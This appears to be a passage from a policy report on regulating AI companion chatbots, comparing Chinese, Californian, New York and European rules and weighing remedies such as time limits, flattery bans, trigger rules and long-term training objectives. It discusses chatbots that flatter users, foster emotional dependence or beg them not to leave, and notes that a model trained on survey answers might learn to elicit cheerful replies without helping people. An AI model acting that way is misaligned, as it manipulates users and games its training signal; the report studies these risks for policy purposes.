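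The ban that comes closest to addressing slow change concerns pandering to users, emotional dependence and damage to real relationships. Translations differ on whether a violation requires all three. In Sixth Tone's version, a company breaks the rule if it panders to users in ways that both induce dependence and damage their relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the three as alternatives. If regulators must show damage to real relationships, they face the same difficulty as researchers in proving that chatbots caused it.

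Translations also differ on reminders. In some English accounts, only users who seem over-reliant get the two-hour reminder. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text has two separate duties. Every user gets a reminder about time after each two hours of continuous use, and users who show signs of over-reliance also get a prominent notice that they are talking to AI.

Companies have to monitor users to find those who are over-reliant. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a draft from December 2025 that would have required companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence while protecting their privacy. The final text requires a notice when a company discovers over-reliance, but doesn't specify how the company should discover it. Suppose 20 users in every 1,000 are over-reliant, and software correctly classifies 90% of both groups. It would flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of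 the other 980, so about five in six notices would go to the wrong people. An unnecessary notice does little harm, but the company would have analysed 1,000 people's private conversations to decide who should get one.

China requires companies to file a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how old they are, data that could help researchers if regulators shared it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that dependence is not a separate category in the assessment. Fines for most violations are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), although regulators can also suspend a service.

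Enforcement has been uneven. ByteDance kept its companion app Maoxiang open when it removed Doubao's custom characters. Minors who use Maoxiang's children's mode can talk to only four characters, all of them tutors. But the app's privacy policy says only that it "may" verify ages, and children can register with an adult's identity number.

| | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
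| Main duties begin | July 2027 | January 2027 | July 2026 |
| Who gets most protection | Minors | Minors | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| Flattery | Companies must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Banned | Pandering banned if it fosters dependence |
| Simulated relationships | Limits on romance and claims of special understanding | No personal relationships | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
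| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions from 16 | No personal details from earlier sessions | Users can delete their history |
| Time | One hour per session and two per day by default | No limit | Reminder every two hours |

### Congress, Europe and Australia

The US Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. States can also use older consumer protection laws, which cover adults. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

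The EU has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that begs someone not to leave might count as manipulative, but the ban is hard to apply to small effects because the likely harm must be significant. European regulators have also used data protection law. Italy's authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check.

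Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was designed mainly for social media and search engines. In its original form, it covers sites where users share chatbot characters with each other, but it can miss a chatbot that only talks to people privately. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual material and self-harm content from children. Both countries' rules cover harmful content, so they would not affect a chatbot that said nothing harmful but gradually took the place of a teenager's friends.

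### Does it help to say "this is AI"?

The most common duty is to disclose that the chatbot is AI. This is probably the least useful duty against slow change, because most users already know. Many participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached to a chatbot they knew was AI.

A notice could still matter at the start of a relationship. The two experiments on first conversations had conflicting results on whether people feel closer to a partner they believe is human. If they do, disclosure might slow early attachment, but someone who has talked to Replika every night for a year won't learn anything from a notice that it is an AI.

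A chatbot's statements about itself may influence users more than a label does. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to the chatbot that mentioned AI's lack of feelings, though that chatbot was also less affectionate in other ways. This gives some support to California's and New York's limits on chatbots' claims of emotion, but little to a standard notice at the top of the screen.

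The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also distress isolated people who have no other confidant. This concern is plausible but needs testing.

### Do breaks and time limits help?

A reminder after two or three hours comes too late for most of the effects researchers have found. Each participant in the British trial talked with the chatbot for a total of 100 to 200 minutes over the month. Even if all of that had happened in one sitting, it would have triggered at most one of SB 243's three-hour reminders. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day.

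Reminders are more relevant to people like the student in Kunming who spent over five hours a day with her Doubao character. She would get two reminders if she talked for five hours without stopping, but none if she talked for half an hour at a time.

Evidence from gambling suggests that few people stop when they see a reminder. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. Only 0.67% of players stopped after a plain message, and 1.39% stopped after a fuller one that told them how few people play that long and corrected common false beliefs. People may leave a conversation more readily than a slot machine, or less readily if they feel they are abandoning someone.

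California's two-hour daily limit should do more than a reminder because it ends the conversation. It is one of the few rules aimed directly at displacement. But it applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches the limit on one chatbot can switch to another company's. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, two hours of using it for homework would also use up the day's allowance.

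China's experience with video games is a further reason for caution. In 2019, the government limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. The limit evidently didn't greatly change players' habits overall, but the records mixed adults' accounts with children's, so the study could have missed an effect on some children.

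### Does it help to make chatbots less friendly?

Restrictions on simulated emotion and flattery have the best experimental support. Warmer chatbots increased attachment in the British trial. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their human company than a neutral one did. A law that makes chatbots less warm and less flattering could plausibly reduce both effects.

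However, these trials included only adults, whom the restrictions mostly don't protect, so lawmakers have to assume that teenagers would respond similarly. Warmth also had no detectable effect on adults' mental health over the month, so the clearest expected benefit of the restrictions is less attachment, which is worth having only if attachment does harm later.

Less friendly chatbots may also comfort people less. In the short experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring companion relieved loneliness much more than a formal assistant did. A lonely 16-year-old in New York may therefore get less relief from a chatbot in 2027 than in 2026. The teenager would still be better off if they called a friend instead, but nobody knows how often teenagers will do that.

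The evidence for restricting memory is weaker. Memory made little difference to most results in the British trial, though it may matter more in relationships that last for years. Some campaigners for GPT-4o valued the history they shared with it, which would be hard to build with a chatbot that forgot everything overnight.

### Who is left out

The largest gap is in protection for adults. In the United States, they get disclosure and crisis protocols, and New York's earlier law adds a reminder every three hours. But according to Just Security, no American statute resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence in adults. A 19-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every evening therefore gets almost none of the protection a 17-year-old would.

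The laws in California and New York probably cover many general-purpose chatbots, and the Virginia commission concluded that separating these from companion apps makes little sense for policy. China's rules distinguish more sharply between tools and companions, and a work assistant that someone gradually comes to confide in could count as either.

No law addresses the practical use of AI in place of other people, such as asking a chatbot instead of a relative for a recipe. A completely impersonal chatbot could comply with every rule and still make conversations between people rarer.

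The laws also don't protect people who don't use AI, such as the husband who hears less about his wife's day. A company can't send him a notice because he has no account, and he has no transcript to show a court.

These gaps partly reflect a choice about how far governments should interfere in relationships. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the American laws with China's draft. In Xin's account, American law lets people decide what relationship they want with AI and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people.

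### "Flattery" and other vague terms

Industry groups say companies can't tell in advance what New York's law forbids. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to terms such as "flattery" and warned that a ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could stop a chatbot from giving basic public health advice. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that the definition of a chatbot also covered tutoring, accessibility and work tools.

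Both groups were commenting on earlier drafts, but the final text didn't resolve the problem. The draft CCIA criticised banned putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, while the final version bans flattery outright, which is simpler but broader. A chatbot that praises a girl's good poem is arguably breaking the law, even if the praise is accurate and kind. A chatbot that calls itself her maths tutor could be implying a professional relationship, and one that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson suggests that it is a human character.

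Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, an independent analyst, shares some of these concerns. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. In the same report, the head of Common Sense Media calls the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety, but the New York State Senate says his organisation helped develop the bill.

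Supporters can reply that a precise list would be easy to evade. If the law banned only the phrase "I love you", companies could train a chatbot to say "you mean everything to me". The attorney general can also issue rules that clarify the law. California's wording requires reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery. This avoids the problem of the poem, but companies and courts will still have to decide what is disproportionate.

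China's law has similar problems. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, say the law needs to define its central concepts and the parties it regulates more clearly. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Xin, Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) adds that regulators still have to turn the law's principles into auditable product designs and decide how far companies should intervene in users' lives.

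### Free speech

In the United States, companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. New York's law restricts what a chatbot says, including its "personal opinions", so it is easier to challenge on these grounds than a limit on time or notifications. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because games are protected speech and the state hadn't shown that violent ones harm children. New York could face a similar problem, since there is limited evidence on how chatbots affect teenagers.

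The courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that the output was speech. The Virginia commission recommends regulating design features instead of content, which may be easier to defend. This distinction works well for memory and notifications, but less well for flattery, because a court can identify flattery only by reading what the chatbot wrote.

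CCIA also argues that restrictions would limit teenagers' access to information, and wants the restrictions to apply only to children under 13, the age used in federal privacy law. But teenagers can look up factual information without a chatbot that says it misses them. The objection is stronger for personal questions, because a 16-year-old may need some warmth before asking about something embarrassing.

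### Age checks

To treat children differently, companies have to check adults' ages too. In California, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. In New York, a company may offer the restricted features only after an age check shows that the user isn't a minor. An adult who refuses the check may therefore get the less warm chatbot meant for children.

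Age checks raise particular privacy concerns because people tell companions things they tell nobody else. A man who talks to a chatbot about his marriage may not want to upload his passport first. Both California and New York try to limit this problem. In California, phones and app stores will pass on only an age bracket, although people who use a web browser may need a facial scan or another check. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous and, in most cases, to delete the information immediately afterwards.

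Children will get around some of these checks, as they do in China by using an adult's identity number. CCIA warns that strict rules could also push teenagers towards foreign or underground services. Chinese users moved between apps after the closures, which shows that people will switch when they lose a companion. A teenager who moves to an unregulated app would lose both the crisis protocol and the limits on flattery.

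## Which policies suit a harm with no single incident or victim?

Slow harm needs policies that work even if nobody can prove that a particular chatbot hurt a particular person. Lawsuits, incident reports and bans mostly fail that test. Rules on how chatbots behave, regular public measurement and spending on human company do better. There is very little evidence on how any of these would work for AI companions, so it makes sense to start with policies that are cheap and easy to reverse.

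### Why the usual remedies fit badly

A woman who tells a chatbot about her working day may tell her husband less about it. To sue the company, he would have to show that he had suffered an injury and that the chatbot had caused it. But the marriage might have cooled anyway, and he lost perhaps only an hour of conversation in any one week. Class actions let people pool small losses, but each couple's circumstances would differ, so a court would struggle to treat them as one case.

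Incident reports depend on somebody noticing an incident. Nothing happened on any evening in this marriage that either spouse would think to report. If a million couples had the same experience, a database of AI incidents might still have no entry about it.

A ban can deal with diffuse harm when the cause is clear. Governments banned leaded petrol without working out which car had harmed which child, because scientists had shown that lead damages children's brains. Nobody has shown anything comparable about AI companions, and a ban would take them away from the people they comfort. A ban would also be hard to draft, since most AI companionship happens on general-purpose chatbots.

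In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha gives three reasons why laws that rely on individual complaints miss harms like this. People often don't know that a system has affected them (the "knowledge gap problem"). If they do know, the harm may be too small to be worth a court case (the "threshold problem"). For example, if five million people each lost something they valued at $20 a year, the total would be $100 million, but none would hire a lawyer. People may also accept a practice because they gain from it, without caring what it does to others (the "egocentrism problem"). A woman who likes her chatbot, for instance, has no complaint to make, and her husband can't make one for her.

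Smuha also argues that harm to society can be more than the sum of harms to individuals. A biased face recognition system harms the people it discriminates against, but everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally. With AI companionship, the shared interest might be in living among people who are used to listening to each other. However, Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and it isn't obvious who does wrong when millions of adults choose to spend the evening with a chatbot. It would be easier to blame a company that designed its chatbot to be hard to leave.

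### What European law misses

The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), written by the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund, applies this argument to current EU law. Lund is concerned with effects that build up from many design decisions, each of them lawful. A million recommendations that push people the same way might do harm even though no single one does.

Three EU laws come close to covering such effects. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms, those with over 45 million monthly users, assess "systemic risks", including risks to mental well-being. But it doesn't specify how serious a gradual, lawful effect must be before a regulator has to act. Product safety law also covers mental health, though in practice only when the harm is concrete, immediate and traceable to the product. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to significant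 harm. A chatbot that did nothing more than ask every evening how work went would probably comply with all three.

Lund recommends that regulators spell out how behavioural influence counts as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, enforce the AI Act's rules on manipulation consistently, and get better access to companies' data, but doesn't propose a new law. These steps would be quicker than passing one, but they may not cover AI companions, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines, and a companion may be neither.

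Lund's analysis also mainly covers systems that recommend posts or products. It describes language models as giving broadly similar responses to everyone, which is a poor description of a companion that has stored two years of what a user has confided in it. The gap in the law may therefore be wider for companions than Lund suggests.

### Tools from environmental law

Environmental law faced a similar problem. One factory's smoke may do no measurable harm to any one person, and the damage may appear decades later in another country. Smuha identifies three mechanisms that EU environmental law uses to protect a shared interest without waiting for a victim to sue.

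**Public impact assessment.** Before approving a large project such as a motorway, authorities must consider its likely environmental effects and let the public comment, including people the project won't harm personally. A similar rule could require a company to publish an assessment before giving a popular chatbot a much warmer default personality. The assessment would have to estimate how the change would affect the time users spend with other people, and anyone could respond. A carers' charity, for example, might point out that the company had surveyed users but not the people who live with them. California will require a narrower assessment that concerns only children.

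A known weakness of environmental assessments is that a project's developer usually prepares the report. An authority can also still approve a harmful project once it has considered the effects. An assessment of a chatbot would also be limited because nobody can yet predict with much confidence how the chatbot will affect friendships.

**Public monitoring.** The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about the state of the environment. A similar body could do the same for AI companionship and friendship. If teenagers in one country stopped turning to each other for help, the public would hear about it from someone other than the AI companies. Smuha concedes that social interests are harder to measure than oil spills but suggests breaking them into parts, as existing indices do for the rule of law.

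**Procedural rights for society.** The Aarhus Convention, an international agreement, lets members of the public request environmental information from authorities, comment on decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court. In Smuha's account, they don't have to show that they have suffered harm. Suppose a health service plans to give AI companions to lonely older patients. With similar rights, relatives and home-care workers could ask for the results of its pilot study, object that the service might then cut home visits, and go to court if it skipped a required assessment.

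These rights mainly concern decisions by public authorities, so they fit the health service better than Replika. Smuha suggests extending them to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media. It is less clear that they should cover private conversations with a companion, and the public's right to information would have to exclude anyone's messages.

### Is AI companionship like pollution?

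Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, extends the environmental comparison by describing AI as a possible "mental contaminant". Regulators once accepted low levels of lead, but scientists now know of no safe level for children. Šucha argues that regulators are repeating the mistake by assessing AI systems one at a time. Someone may use a companion, a video feed and a writing assistant on the same day, and each could be judged low-risk without anyone examining their combined effect.

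The effects of different AI systems could combine in three ways, and each would call for a different policy. If the effects add up, any reduction in use helps a little. If one system strengthens another's effect, regulators need to find the harmful combinations. If nothing happens until total exposure passes some threshold, limits matter only for people near or above it, and a rule that cut everyone's use by ten minutes might achieve almost nothing. Researchers don't know which, if any, describes AI companionship.

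Part of the comparison works well. Pollution affects people who didn't choose it, as the woman's habit affects her husband, and its effects can take years to appear. But people seek out companions for comfort, unlike lead, and Šucha acknowledges that human agency makes the two cases different. Lead exposure also has a standard measure, the concentration of lead in the blood. Šucha proposes measuring exposure to AI by its frequency, duration, intensity, variety and timing in a person's life, but these would be hard to combine into one number, since an hour of help with algebra is not the same dose as an hour of romance.

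The biggest difference is in the evidence. Lead's harm is established, while Šucha presents the cumulative effects of AI as speculative and names findings that would count against them. For example, Šucha says the hypothesis that AI-mediated contact reduces empathy would look weaker if heavy and light users didn't differ in empathy after researchers adjusted for how much they socialise. But if AI use made people less empathetic by displacing time with other people, adjusting for that time would hide the effect.

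### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on motor cars that expected the most serious problem to be dust from untarred roads.

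The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait and find that it is too late. The dilemma concerns AI in general, but the report also says that people are using companions "far ahead of evidence, safety frameworks and regulation". It says companions can relieve loneliness in the short term, but warns of dependency and manipulation.

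UN News (2026) explains the dilemma slightly differently, saying that the technology may have changed by the time there is enough evidence. This problem is separate from the difficulty of reversing habits, and either can occur without the other. For example, a ten-year study of today's chatbots could be out of date even if habits are easy to reverse.

The evidence is mixed on how soon it becomes too late to intervene. The protests over GPT-4o, which was 15 months old when OpenAI first withdrew it, suggest that some people become hard to separate from a companion fairly quickly. But many others drift away on their own, as most of the Replika users who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up survey had done.

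Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. This is a useful test for the remedies people have proposed for AI, most of which could be combined.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main cost | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that tighten at a set level | Legislature, statistics office, regulator | Yearly surveys and false alarms | Easy, if the rule also relaxes |
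| Sunset clauses | Legislature | Repeated reviews, uncertainty for companies | Automatic |
| Design duties | Legislature, regulator, companies | Less comfort for some users | Fairly easy |
| Training for long-term benefit | Developers | Long studies, slower development | Needs retraining |
| Developers' policies on reliance | Developers | Users may leave for rivals | Very easy, even when it shouldn't be |
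| Spending on human company | Governments, councils, universities | Staff and public money | Easy, but people lose a service |

### Rules that tighten or expire

A trigger-based rule sets out in advance what will happen if an indicator crosses a set level. Fisheries have used such rules for years. On the American west coast, the main sardine fishery closes when scientists estimate that the stock has fallen below 150,000 tonnes, as happened in 2015. Nobody had to prove that fishing had caused the fall, which would have been difficult because sardine numbers also depend on ocean temperature.

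For AI companions, the indicator could be the share of people aged 16 to 24 who told no other person about their last serious problem. Suppose a yearly survey of 5,000 of them first puts the share at 20%. Chance alone could move the result by about 1.6 points between two surveys, so the law might set the trigger at a rise of three points that lasts two years. Companies would then have to stop their chatbots from sending young people unprompted messages until the figure came back down.

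The indicator might rise because of a pandemic or high rents rather than chatbots. A trigger should therefore start an investigation and a mild restriction, not a ban. Šucha similarly proposes automatic reviews when effects approach a threshold, but nobody knows where the threshold for harm to friendships lies. Setting the level would partly be a political choice about how much change a society will accept before it investigates the cause.

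A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage from a mistaken rule, but the law can expire before a slow effect appears. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, while letting people keep those they already owned. In 2004, the criminologist Christopher Koper, who had evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, judged it premature to reach firm conclusions about its effect on gun crime, but Congress still let it lapse. A five-year limit on flattery by AI companions could also lapse before its effect was known, unless the law funded a study large enough to detect a small effect.

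### Design duties and training

A design duty requires or forbids certain chatbot behaviour. A regulator can enforce one, such as New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors, by testing the chatbot, without having to find anyone the chatbot hurt. The best evidence for design duties comes from trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots, but those trials didn't test laws, and some companies might comply in ways that make no difference to users.

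Developers could also change what they train chatbots to do. Denton and colleagues call the usual reliance on people's immediate judgements "myopic". They want training to use signals that cover whole conversations, and eventually months or years, and to balance immediate and long-term benefit. In its simplest form, the score for a reply could be:

*R = (1 − w)S + wL*

Here *S* is how much the user likes the reply now, *L* is its predicted long-term benefit, and *w* is the weight given to the long term. Suppose a lonely man asks a chatbot to keep him company all evening. Agreeing warmly scores 8 for *S* and 4 for *L*, while chatting for a bit and then suggesting that he ring his brother scores 6 for *S* and 7 for *L*. Training favours the first reply when *w* is 0 and the second when *w* is above 0.4.

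Finding *L* is the hard part. Denton and colleagues point out that companies behind recommendation systems also moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but usually measured it by whether people kept coming back. By that measure, a companion would be a great success if a man talked to it every night for three years because he had nobody else. Diaries and repeated surveys would be more informative, but they are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after developers have finished training the model. A change in someone's life is also hard to trace to one feature of a chatbot.

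Large developers are better placed than most universities to solve part of this problem, because detecting a very small effect takes thousands of people per group. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. A company could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a model and ask about their friendships a year later. If it trained the model on their answers, the model might learn to elicit cheerful answers without improving people's lives. Denton and colleagues propose a direction for research but don't test a training method, so there is no evidence yet that this would work.

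### Developers' own policies

Some developers already have rules on reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude is supposed to provide it while encouraging them to have other sources too. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. On a set of difficult conversations, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the company's rules on reliance, up from 50%.

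Those scores show that a company can change how its chatbot replies, but they don't show whether users then saw more of their friends. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. The estimate depends on signs in conversations, so it could easily miss someone who has stopped calling a friend.

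Companies can adopt voluntary policies quickly, and these policies can cover adults in countries with no relevant law. But many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't. A law that applied to every company would remove some of that pressure. Publishing the results of reliance tests would also help, since the UN panel found over 40 types of AI governance instrument but little evidence of how well they work in practice.

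### Paying for human company

Governments could also make human company easier to find. Lonely people benefit from company whatever caused their loneliness, so governments could do this without first establishing how chatbots affect friendships.

In 2021, Maninder Kahlon and colleagues reported a trial with 240 adults in Texas who received meals at home. Half also got regular phone calls from one of 16 briefly trained callers, who mostly listened. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen more among those who got the calls, by about 0.48 SD on one scale. Trials of AI companions have lacked isolated people like these. But the comparison group got no calls, so the trial doesn't show that a person does better than a chatbot, and a four-week result doesn't show that the benefit lasts for years. In 2011, Christopher Masi and colleagues pooled 20 randomised trials of programmes against loneliness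 and found a smaller average benefit of about 0.2 SD.

The main cost is staff. If each call takes 15 minutes, one person can make about 28 calls in a seven-hour day, so phoning a million people daily would take about 36,000 full-time callers. Universities can more cheaply pair up first-year students to text each other, which worked better than a chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues.

### Is this paternalism?

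Policies that protect contented adults from their own choices are paternalistic, and Denton and colleagues accept that long-term training raises this problem. What people want now may conflict with what is good for them, and cultures disagree about what makes a good life. An engineer who decides that users need more friends may be imposing a sociable person's tastes on people who like solitude.

The objection that these policies are paternalistic applies less to some than to others. Measurement and phone calls restrict nobody. A rule that protects a husband's interests isn't paternalistic towards his wife, though it would need better evidence that her chatbot habit harms him. A law could also make chatbots less flattering by default and let adults change the setting, which is milder than a ban.

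Training can't be neutral, because a developer has to reward something. Rewarding whatever pleases people in the moment favours their immediate wishes over their considered ones. The least paternalistic option may be to ask users what they want on reflection. A user who wants to stay in touch with her sister could ask the chatbot to remind her to ring. But people who would rather not think about their habits are unlikely to give such instructions.

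### Acting on weak evidence, or waiting

Past technologies show that governments can regulate too late or too soon. Governments that waited for proof about lead let it harm children for decades. But a government that had restricted home internet access in 1998, after the first Pittsburgh study, would have been responding to harms that had mostly faded by the follow-up study.

A rough rule is to act now if:

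*p × H > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the slow harm is real, *H* is how much more of it we would prevent by acting now than by waiting, and *C* is the loss that acting would cause. If a restriction would prevent five times as much loss as it causes, it is worth adopting when the chance of harm is above 20%. Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula for AI companions, but it shows why different remedies need different amounts of evidence. A few extra survey questions cost so little that even a small chance of harm justifies them. Making chatbots colder for every adult would take away comfort that people demonstrably get, so it needs a much stronger case.

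Waiting is more useful if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. American states are adopting different rules at different times, so researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in states that still allow AI companions to flatter users and remember them for a long time. This would not be possible if every government adopted the same rule at once. For a good comparison, researchers would need to survey both groups before New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
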